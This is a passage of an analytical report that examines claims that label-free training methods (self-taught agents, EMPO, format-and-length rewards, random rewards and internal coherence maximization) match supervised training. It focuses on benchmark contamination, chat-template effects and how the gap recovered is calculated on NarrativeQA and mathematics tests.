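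The shared base model is a strong defence here, because all four versions start from the same parameters and face the same questions. The 15 points that document training adds to Llama on NarrativeQA are therefore a real gain for that model. Neither Microsoft nor Meta has released the training data for these models, so the base models may already have trained on NarrativeQA's training split. But labels still added 9.0 and 6.5 points after document training, and they should have added less if the models had already learned most of what the split offers. This is only moderate evidence, because a model can learn an answer style and fail to use it under a different prompt.

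Caccia and colleagues' other results show how misleading an old supervised baseline would be. Llama 3.1 scored 38.0 on NarrativeQA with the book in its prompt and no further training, 6 points above Izacard and Grave's supervised record. A newer supervised baseline, a Llama trained on the labels with access to retrieved passages and a knowledge module, scored 40.8.

Later work has extended this approach without testing parity. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) trains a second network to produce the extra parameters from a single pass over a document. It compares the results with ordinary context distillation, which trains a model to imitate a copy that has the document in its prompt, so neither method is a supervised baseline.

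Training on a benchmark's training split is a more serious problem when the test documents also come from that split. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) draws the 40 documents for its NarrativeQA experiments, each 10,000 to 20,000 tokens long, from the dataset's official training and development splits. If the base model had trained on NarrativeQA's training split, it had already seen some of the test questions with their answers, so the test was contaminated. A comparison between two ways of storing a document in the same model might still be valid, but a comparison with a supervised system would not be.

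### A "self-taught" model that used reference answers

A method's name can suggest less supervision than it uses. In *Self-Taught Agentic Long-Context Understanding*, Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B ask itself clarifying questions about a long text, find the relevant paragraphs and then answer the original question. They wrote that their method generates data "without relying on laborious human annotations or stronger teacher models".

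The original questions, however, came from NarrativeQA's training split, which supplied 14,700 question-answer pairs. For each question, the model explored up to eight clarifying questions at each step, to a depth of three. Zhuang and colleagues selected the most promising examples of the model's own reasoning using both ROUGE-L against the human reference answer and GPT-4o mini's verdict on whether the answer was correct. They fine-tuned the model on those examples, then trained it to prefer good attempts to bad ones, again using GPT-4o mini to identify the bad ones.

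The paper's abstract reports an answer recall of 97.8% on NarrativeQA. This is roughly the proportion of training questions for which the search found a correct answer, not a test score, and the search could check its attempts against the reference.

On the test, which used inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and GPT-4o as the judge, accuracy on NarrativeQA rose from 38.0% to 56.0%. Because the judge accepts different wordings, imitating the dataset's terse style probably accounts for less of this gain than it would of a similar gain in F1. The gain still comes from supervised training on the same dataset, so it can't support a claim that labels are unnecessary.

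In the method's defence, nobody had to annotate the reasoning steps, and the gains extended to datasets that Zhuang and colleagues had not used for fine-tuning. Accuracy rose by 31.1 points on HotpotQA and 21.7 on Natural Questions, so the model learned more than NarrativeQA's conventions. But accuracy rose by only 2 points on InfiniteBench's free-form questions about long documents, whose format is closer to NarrativeQA's. Repeating the selection without the reference answers would show how much those answers contributed.

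*SPELL* (2025) has a better claim to be label-free. A single model writes questions about long documents, answers them, and learns from the results through reinforcement learning. The paper notes that the wording of correct answers can vary so much that string matching and simple majority votes give unreliable rewards. It reports consistent gains on six long-context question-answering benchmarks. Improvement over the starting model is a more modest claim than parity, and it depends less on whether that model was exposed to benchmark training data. Exposure still matters for how well the result would carry over to an unexposed model.

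### One label-free method on three base models

In *A Self-Consistency-Based Reranking for Narrative Question Answering*, Mohamed and Hamdi (2026) applied a method that requires no labels or training to several base models on NarrativeQA, and also fine-tuned each model on the training split. In the label-free method, the model writes five answers to each question, and a separate program chooses the one closest in meaning to the other four.

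Mohamed and Hamdi used the summary setting and measured BERTScore, which uses a neural network's representations of words to measure how similar an answer is to the reference. The last two rows of the table, added for this report, give the gap recovered.

| | FLAN-T5-Base | FLAN-T5-Small | Pegasus-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, one answer | 82.32 | 81.73 | 72.50 |
| Base model, chosen from five | 84.32 | 82.79 | 72.96 |
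| Fine-tuned, one answer | 83.38 | 82.75 | 85.82 |
| Fine-tuned, chosen from five | 86.66 | 84.45 | 87.07 |
| Gap recovered, fine-tuned with one answer | 189% | 104% | 3% |
| Gap recovered, fine-tuned with five answers | 46% | 39% | 3% |

Fine-tuning added 13.3 points to Pegasus but only about 1 point to each FLAN-T5 model. Google pretrained Pegasus for summarisation, whereas the FLAN-T5 models had already learned from many labelled question-answering datasets, whether or not NarrativeQA was one of them. The difference is consistent with this earlier training having already provided most of the gain from supervision. A paper that tested only FLAN-T5-Base could therefore report that a label-free method beats supervised training, while one that tested only Pegasus would conclude that performance depends almost entirely on labels.

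The three models also differ in size and design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of exposure. Pegasus may have been poor at any kind of question answering until it had some labelled examples. Small gaps are also hard to interpret, because even poor answers tend to get a high BERTScore and the paper gives no error bars. Mohamed and Hamdi acknowledge that relying on this one metric is a limitation and plan to add ROUGE, F1 and exact match.

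Pegasus rises from 72.50 to 87.07, and fine-tuning on NarrativeQA's labels accounts for 13.32 of those 14.57 points. Choosing from five answers adds only the remaining 1.25, although the full rise is emphasised as evidence for choosing among several answers.

The apparent wins for the FLAN-T5 models also depend on giving the label-free system five attempts and the supervised one a single attempt. When both get five, the fine-tuned model leads by 2.3 points for FLAN-T5-Base and 1.7 points for FLAN-T5-Small.

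## Claims that label-free reinforcement learning matches supervised training in mathematics

Researchers have tested claims of parity most directly in mathematics. In 2025, several groups reported that a language model could learn to solve problems about as well when trained without the answers as with them. The large gains were mostly on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that these models could recite many of the problems in the standard tests.

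That is mainly exposure to test items, so the size of its effect can't be carried over to training splits, but the same reasoning applies. If a reward that contains no information about correctness raises a model's score, the model must already have had what it needed to improve, whether from test items, a training split or ordinary text.

### Rewarding agreement instead of correctness

In the usual form of reinforcement learning for mathematics, a program compares each final answer with the reference answer and rewards a match. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples several solutions to each question and judges each one against the rest of its group:

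advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely. Label-free versions do the same but use a different reward, such as the model's confidence in its answer or how well that answer agrees with its other attempts.

*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced EMPO, a method that rewards agreement among a model's answers. In the mathematics experiments, the model writes seven solutions to each question, and a program groups those with the same final answer. Each solution's reward is its group's share of the seven. If four solutions end in 12, two in 10 and one in 9, the rewards are 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14, regardless of which answer is correct. This pushes the model towards its most common answer. To limit the risk of making the model confident in wrong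 answers, EMPO skips questions on which the answers are very scattered or already nearly unanimous.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 20,000 questions without using the answers. The model's average score on five tests rose from 30.7 to 48.1, compared with 46.8 after GRPO training with reference answers. The gain without answers was 17.4 points, or 108% of the 16.1-point gain with them.

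EMPO's lead over GRPO comes from one small test, AMC 2023. Scores on it move in steps of 2.5 points, which implies 40 questions, and EMPO got three more right than GRPO. Without that test, the averages are 43.9 for EMPO and 44.2 for GRPO, so "comparable" is a fair description. The share of the gap recovered also depends on the supervised baseline. It would be 93% against Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the model, which averaged 49.4, and 210% against supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, which reached 39.0.

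### Finishing problems from their first words

Wu and colleagues gave models the first part of each test problem and let them continue. One competition problem in MATH-500, which is to count the values of n for which 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word and then solved it correctly.

Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Given the first 40%, Qwen reproduced the rest in 39.2% of cases. On a version of LiveMathBench released in May 2025, after the model's release, it reproduced none of the problems from their first 60%.

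Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of MATH-500 problems when shown only the first 60% of each, against 2.4% for Llama. This comparison is weaker evidence than the word-for-word completions, because the same Llama model solved only 1.6% of the complete problems. The instruction-tuned Llama, which solved 43.6% of the complete problems, still answered 15.0% of the truncated ones correctly, so a model can sometimes reach the right answer without remembering the question.

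The newer Qwen3 models gave similar results, but the base and chat versions differed. Qwen3-14B-Base completed 43.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while the chat version completed only 7.4%. Later training can apparently stop this kind of prompt from revealing text that a model has memorized, so a low figure for a chat model is weak evidence that its developers avoided training on the benchmark.

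The table lists Qwen2.5-Math-7B's completion rates beside its results with EMPO. The gap recovered is this report's own calculation. Wu and colleagues used a larger AMC set of 83 problems.

| Test | Base model | GRPO with answers | EMPO | Gap recovered | Problems completed from first 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 64.8 | 77.8 | 78.0 | 102% | 54.6% |
| AMC 2023 | 40.0 | 57.5 | 65.0 | 143% | 42.2% |
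| AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0% |
| Minerva Math | 15.1 | 39.7 | 40.4 | 103% | 0.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 26.7 | 39.1 | 37.3 | 85% | not tested |

Qwen's training data clearly included many of the problems in the first three tests. But Qwen could complete almost none of the Minerva Math problems, and EMPO closed the whole gap with supervised training there too, so memorised test items can't be the only reason the two methods perform equally well.

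Qwen may also have memorised training questions. EMPO's 20,000 questions came from NuminaMath, a public collection of problems paired with solutions. If Qwen had trained on those solutions, its most common answer to a question would often be the one in the collection, and rewarding that answer would amount to rewarding the human label. EMPO's filter would remove questions whose answers the model recalled reliably, because all its attempts would agree, but not those whose answers it recalled only some of the time. Wu and colleagues examined only test sets. Running their truncated-problem test on the training questions would take little compute and would test for training-split exposure more directly.

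### Random rewards

Shao and colleagues had reported that even random rewards improved Qwen's mathematics scores, and Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment. They rewarded each solution with probability one half, regardless of its content. In another run they rewarded only solutions that matched a common wrong answer. Both kinds of training clearly raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, but had little effect on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's accuracy or lowered it.

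A random reward can have a consistent effect because of a safeguard in GRPO. The algorithm stops reinforcing a change once a token's probability has moved more than about 20% from its old value. With random rewards, the updates cancel out on average while the probability stays within that band. Outside the band, the average update pushes the probability back toward it. A token with an old probability of 0.85 would have to exceed 1.02 to leave the band at the top, which is impossible, so it can only be pushed up. A token at 0.5 can be pushed either way, because it can fall below 0.4 or rise above 0.6. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen outputs that the model already gave a high probability, including memorized answers.

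To see what happens without memory, the researchers generated new arithmetic problems, such as evaluating a long expression of fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems with five steps of calculation and, separately, on 700 with ten. Exact answers were too rare to give a useful signal, so the reward depended on how close the model's answer a came to the true value b:

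reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

The paper adds a tiny constant to |b| to avoid dividing by zero. An answer of 100.5 when the true value is 100 would earn about 0.75. With this reward, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the original model's best of 16 attempts. With random rewards or rewards for wrong answers, training was unstable and brought marginal gains at most, which faded as the problems got longer. Inverting the reward, so that worse answers earned more, made performance collapse.

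Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination explains the gains from random rewards on MATH-500. Their generated arithmetic problems are free of memorised answers, but they differ from MATH-500 in other ways. They require many exact calculations in a row, while competition problems mostly require finding a method. The correct reward for the arithmetic problems was also graded, so it carried more information than the right-or-wrong reward used on MATH-500.

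More importantly, the model was less confident on the arithmetic, with typical probabilities of around 0.5 for the digits of an answer on the ten-step problems. According to the researchers' explanation of the safeguard, random rewards should help wherever a model is confident and usually right, whether it remembers the answer or works it out. A fairer comparison would use new competition problems that the model solves as confidently as the old ones.

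The experiment also didn't include EMPO or any other method that rewards the model's most common answer. Such a reward is informative whenever the most common answer tends to be right. Generated arithmetic would be a poor test of it, because seven attempts at a long decimal might never agree. The random-reward results give reason to doubt that Qwen's MATH-500 scores are good evidence about rewards in general, but they don't show that EMPO fails on new problems.

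### The chat template

Part of the apparent improvement was available without any training, by removing the chat template, the fixed set of markers that separates a user's message from the model's reply. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had not been tuned on chats, and it scored 72.2 on MATH-500 without the template and 50.6 with it. For the instruction-tuned version the difference was small, 83.6 against 82.2.

A researcher who measures the starting score with the template can report a gain of over 20 points from training that only brings the model back to how well it performed without the template. Wu and colleagues found that this accounted for much of the gain in their replication.

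Zhang and colleagues added an instruction to EMPO's prompt because it helped the base model, and measured a starting score of 64.8 on MATH. If the true starting score were 72.2, EMPO and GRPO would each have gained about 6 points instead of 13. This estimate is approximate because the two papers' evaluations differ in other details. EMPO would still recover about 100% of the gap, but both methods would have improved the model much less.

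### Gains on tests from 2025

*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best reply to the contamination argument. Its reward checks whether the solution presents its answer in the proper mathematical form and favours solutions about half as long as the maximum allowed, regardless of what the answer is. On the usual tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score rose from 36.6 to 56.8 with this reward and to 53.0 with a reward for correct answers.

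They then used AIME 2025, the LiveMathBench version and Minerva Math, tests on which Wu and colleagues had found little or no sign of memorisation. The first two date from after the model's release, but Minerva Math is older.

| Training reward | AIME 2025 | Minerva Math | LiveMathBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 3.3 | 7.4 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| Correct answers | 16.7 | 17.3 | 15.0 | 16.3 |
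| Format only | 16.7 | 16.2 | 11.0 | 14.6 |
| Format and length | 23.3 | 23.2 | 10.0 | 18.8 |

Memorised test items can't explain the label-free gain of 13.6 points, at least on the two new tests. But the base model was again tested with a template. Without one, Wu and colleagues measured 16.7, 14.7 and 7.0 for the same model on these tests, an average of 12.8. Removing the template would therefore account for more than half of the gain. The AIME score of 16.7 may have been lucky, since it was only five correct answers out of 30, and averaging 16 attempts per question lowered the three-test average to 9.3. Even with that lower average, the model achieves about 30% of the gain without a template before any training.

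Some of the improvement looks real, since the score on Minerva Math, the largest of the three tests, rose from 14.7 to 23.2. The apparent advantage over training with correct answers is much less certain. The label-free model leads by two questions on AIME 2025 and trails on LiveMathBench, and none of the three differences is statistically significant if the two models' errors are independent.

The supervised baseline may also have been weak. Oat-Zero-7B, which other researchers trained with correct answers, averaged 60.0 in the same evaluation on the usual tests. Measured against that model, the format-and-length reward recovers 86% of the gap instead of 123%.

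Xin and colleagues also tried other model families and reported that their method reached over 90% of the performance of training with answers. That percentage divides one final score by the other, so it gives the method credit for points the base model already had. The gap recovered, calculated here from the averages on the usual tests, is lower for three of the models:

| Base model | Before training | Correct answers | Format and length | Ratio of final scores | Gap recovered |
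|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.7 | 97% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with extra mathematics training | 18.7 | 38.7 | 35.7 | 92% | 85% |
| Mathstral 7B | 23.6 | 32.9 | 31.8 | 97% | 88% |

These are still large shares for a reward computed without the correct answer, and they show that the effect isn't confined to Qwen. However, the Llama model had been trained further on mathematical text before the experiment, and Mathstral is also a mathematics model. As with GSM1k, new questions prevent a model from using memorised answers, but it can still benefit from earlier practice.

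### Drawing out existing skills

Both groups think that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model use its existing skills more reliably, so a crude signal can produce much of the improvement that a correct one does. Their evidence is pass@k, the proportion of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. With 64 attempts per problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 94.0% of MATH-500 before any reinforcement learning. After training it solved 94.4%, whether the reward was for correct answers or for format and length. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that the base model caught up with the models trained with EMPO and GRPO as the number of attempts grew.

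EMPO's results outside mathematics also fit this explanation. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-3B scored 6.8% before training, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten options, so it often failed to give an answer in the required form. EMPO raised the score to 34.1% and GRPO to 35.2%. Putting five worked examples in the prompt, without any training, raised it to 35.3%. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from training than from worked examples. Its score rose from 32.1% to 46.8% with worked examples, 50.1% with EMPO and 54.5% with GRPO, so EMPO achieved 80% of GRPO's gain.

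If neither method teaches the model much, similar results are unsurprising. That doesn't explain where the model's skills came from, but Zhang and colleagues give a reason to suspect earlier supervision. When they applied EMPO to Llama 3 models without instruction tuning, the answers were too inconsistent for training to work. They attribute the difference between Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 to Qwen2.5's pretraining data, which mixed web text with question-answer pairs written by instruction-tuned Qwen2 models. Those older models had learned from human-written examples, so Qwen2.5 could have benefited indirectly from human labels before EMPO started.

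The Llama experiments began with an instruction-tuned model instead, an approach the paper calls semi-supervised. EMPO raised Llama 3.2 3B Instruct from 20.8 to 26.3, while GRPO raised it to 27.0, so EMPO achieved 89% of GRPO's gain. The Qwen experiments were arguably semi-supervised too, because Alibaba had already done the supervised part.

### How much depends on the evaluation

Differences of a few points between methods are also hard to trust because scores depend heavily on how the test is run. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) rescored published models with one prompt family, one answer checker and 32 attempts per question. On AIME 2024, Open-RS3-1.5B fell from a reported 46.7 to 30.9 and STILL-3-1.5B from 39.3 to 31.5. Other scores rose, including that of an Nvidia model, which gained 6.4 points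 on AMC 2023. On tests as small as AIME, random seeds and sampling settings alone can move a score by 3 to 5 points.

These figures show how unstable the reported scores are, but not how much reinforcement learning helped, because the comparison leaves out the base models that the trained models started from.

Tu and colleagues also repeated the truncated-problem test. Given 80% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 58.0% of MATH-500 and none of AIME 2025. As a control, they tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, where it completed fewer questions exactly than a Llama model did (12.5% against 19.9%). Qwen therefore isn't just unusually good at guessing how a sentence ends.

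They propose a minimum standard for reporting results. Researchers would give the base model and the trained model the same number of attempts, plot accuracy against that number, run at least three seeds, and report how often each model declines to answer. They would also screen each benchmark for contamination and include at least one that shows no sign of it. This standard would have caught most of the problems described above. But the truncated-problem check is designed to detect memorized test items, so a model trained only on a benchmark's training split could pass it.

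### Unsupervised elicitation

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* makes a broader claim of parity, covering truthfulness and helpfulness as well as mathematics. Its method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), has a model label a set of examples as true or false and then trains the model on those labels. It searches for the labels with the highest

score = α × Σ log p(label | its example, all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

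The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the rest, which suggests the labels all follow one idea, such as mathematical correctness. The second term penalises, for instance, marking two different answers to one problem as true. α sets the balance between the terms. The search starts with a few random labels, adds or changes one label at a time, and sometimes accepts a worse score to avoid getting stuck.

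The experiments used Llama 3.1 models without instruction tuning. The table gives accuracy. Base scores are rounded as in the paper, and the gap recovered was calculated for this report.

| Task | Base model | Trained on reference or human labels | Trained on ICM's labels | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, judging solutions | 48 | 78.1 | 77.0 | 96% |
| TruthfulQA, judging claims | 60 | 92.0 | 90.9 | 97% |
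| Alpaca, choosing the better reply | 50 | 65.5 | 68.0 | 116% |

The Alpaca result is less impressive than it looks because ICM beat training on noisy human labels. Each training label came from a single annotator, while each test label was the majority vote of four. Nobody measured how well training on cleaner labels would have done.

The researchers found their results suspiciously close to those from training on the real labels, so they reran the method on a copy of the data with the labels deleted. One of them also reproduced the findings with separate code and a different model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Labels with the same overall accuracy as ICM's but with randomly placed mistakes worked substantially worse, so random errors don't explain the result. These checks make a programming error unlikely, but they don't address what the models had learned in pretraining.

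The paper offers four arguments on that question. The first is that the base models scored close to chance. This is weak evidence, because Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiment showed that a model can have an ordinary starting score despite earlier exposure, and Qwen's trouble with the chat template shows how far a model's score can understate its ability because of the prompt. The second is that turning GSM8K and TruthfulQA into true-or-false tasks changed their format. That would make word-for-word recall less useful, but a model that has memorized the answer to a GSM8K problem can still use it to judge someone else's solution.

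The researchers also point out that random rewards don't improve Llama the way they improve Qwen. This is better evidence, but it comes from competition problems, not from the datasets used here.

Their strongest evidence is an experiment with Claude 4 Sonnet on preference data that they say was not in its pretraining. They trained one reward model, which scores an assistant's replies, on ICM's labels and another on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. Chat assistants trained with the two reward models did equally well on average, but when the reward models themselves were tested, the one trained on 5,000 human labels was better on average. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM was slightly ahead. ICM therefore matched human labels less fully with the stronger model on data it had not seen, although that data also differed from the public benchmarks in many other ways.

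Later tests suggest that ICM's elaborate search isn't essential. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues) compared ICM with simpler methods. One of these puts the model's own labels into the prompt as worked examples, has the model relabel the data, and repeats. According to *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), this method produced labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less compute.

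Canavan and colleagues then used this method and several others to test whether label-free methods still work on less favorable data. They took the GSM8K solutions from the ICM experiments and added a sentence to each prompt in which a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. Accuracy fell by more than 10 points for most methods. Adding punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and changing the tense by less than 2. The methods seem to find whatever distinction is most prominent to the model, which on an unmodified benchmark is often correctness. Training on a benchmark's labels could be one reason correctness is so prominent there, though the study didn't test this.

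Theoretical work has started to describe these methods in similar terms. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains their success by treating the pretrained model as a strong prior, meaning that it favours some labellings over others before any training on the task. The paper calls the search for coherent labels unsupervised but the whole pipeline semi-supervised. *Position* (2026) likewise argues that in computer vision, human supervision can enter a supposedly unsupervised model through its data and training objective.

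A researcher could test this for ICM by choosing a model with open training data and first searching that data for the benchmark's questions and answers. OLMo 2 would be a poor choice for GSM8K because its developers trained it on that dataset's training split.
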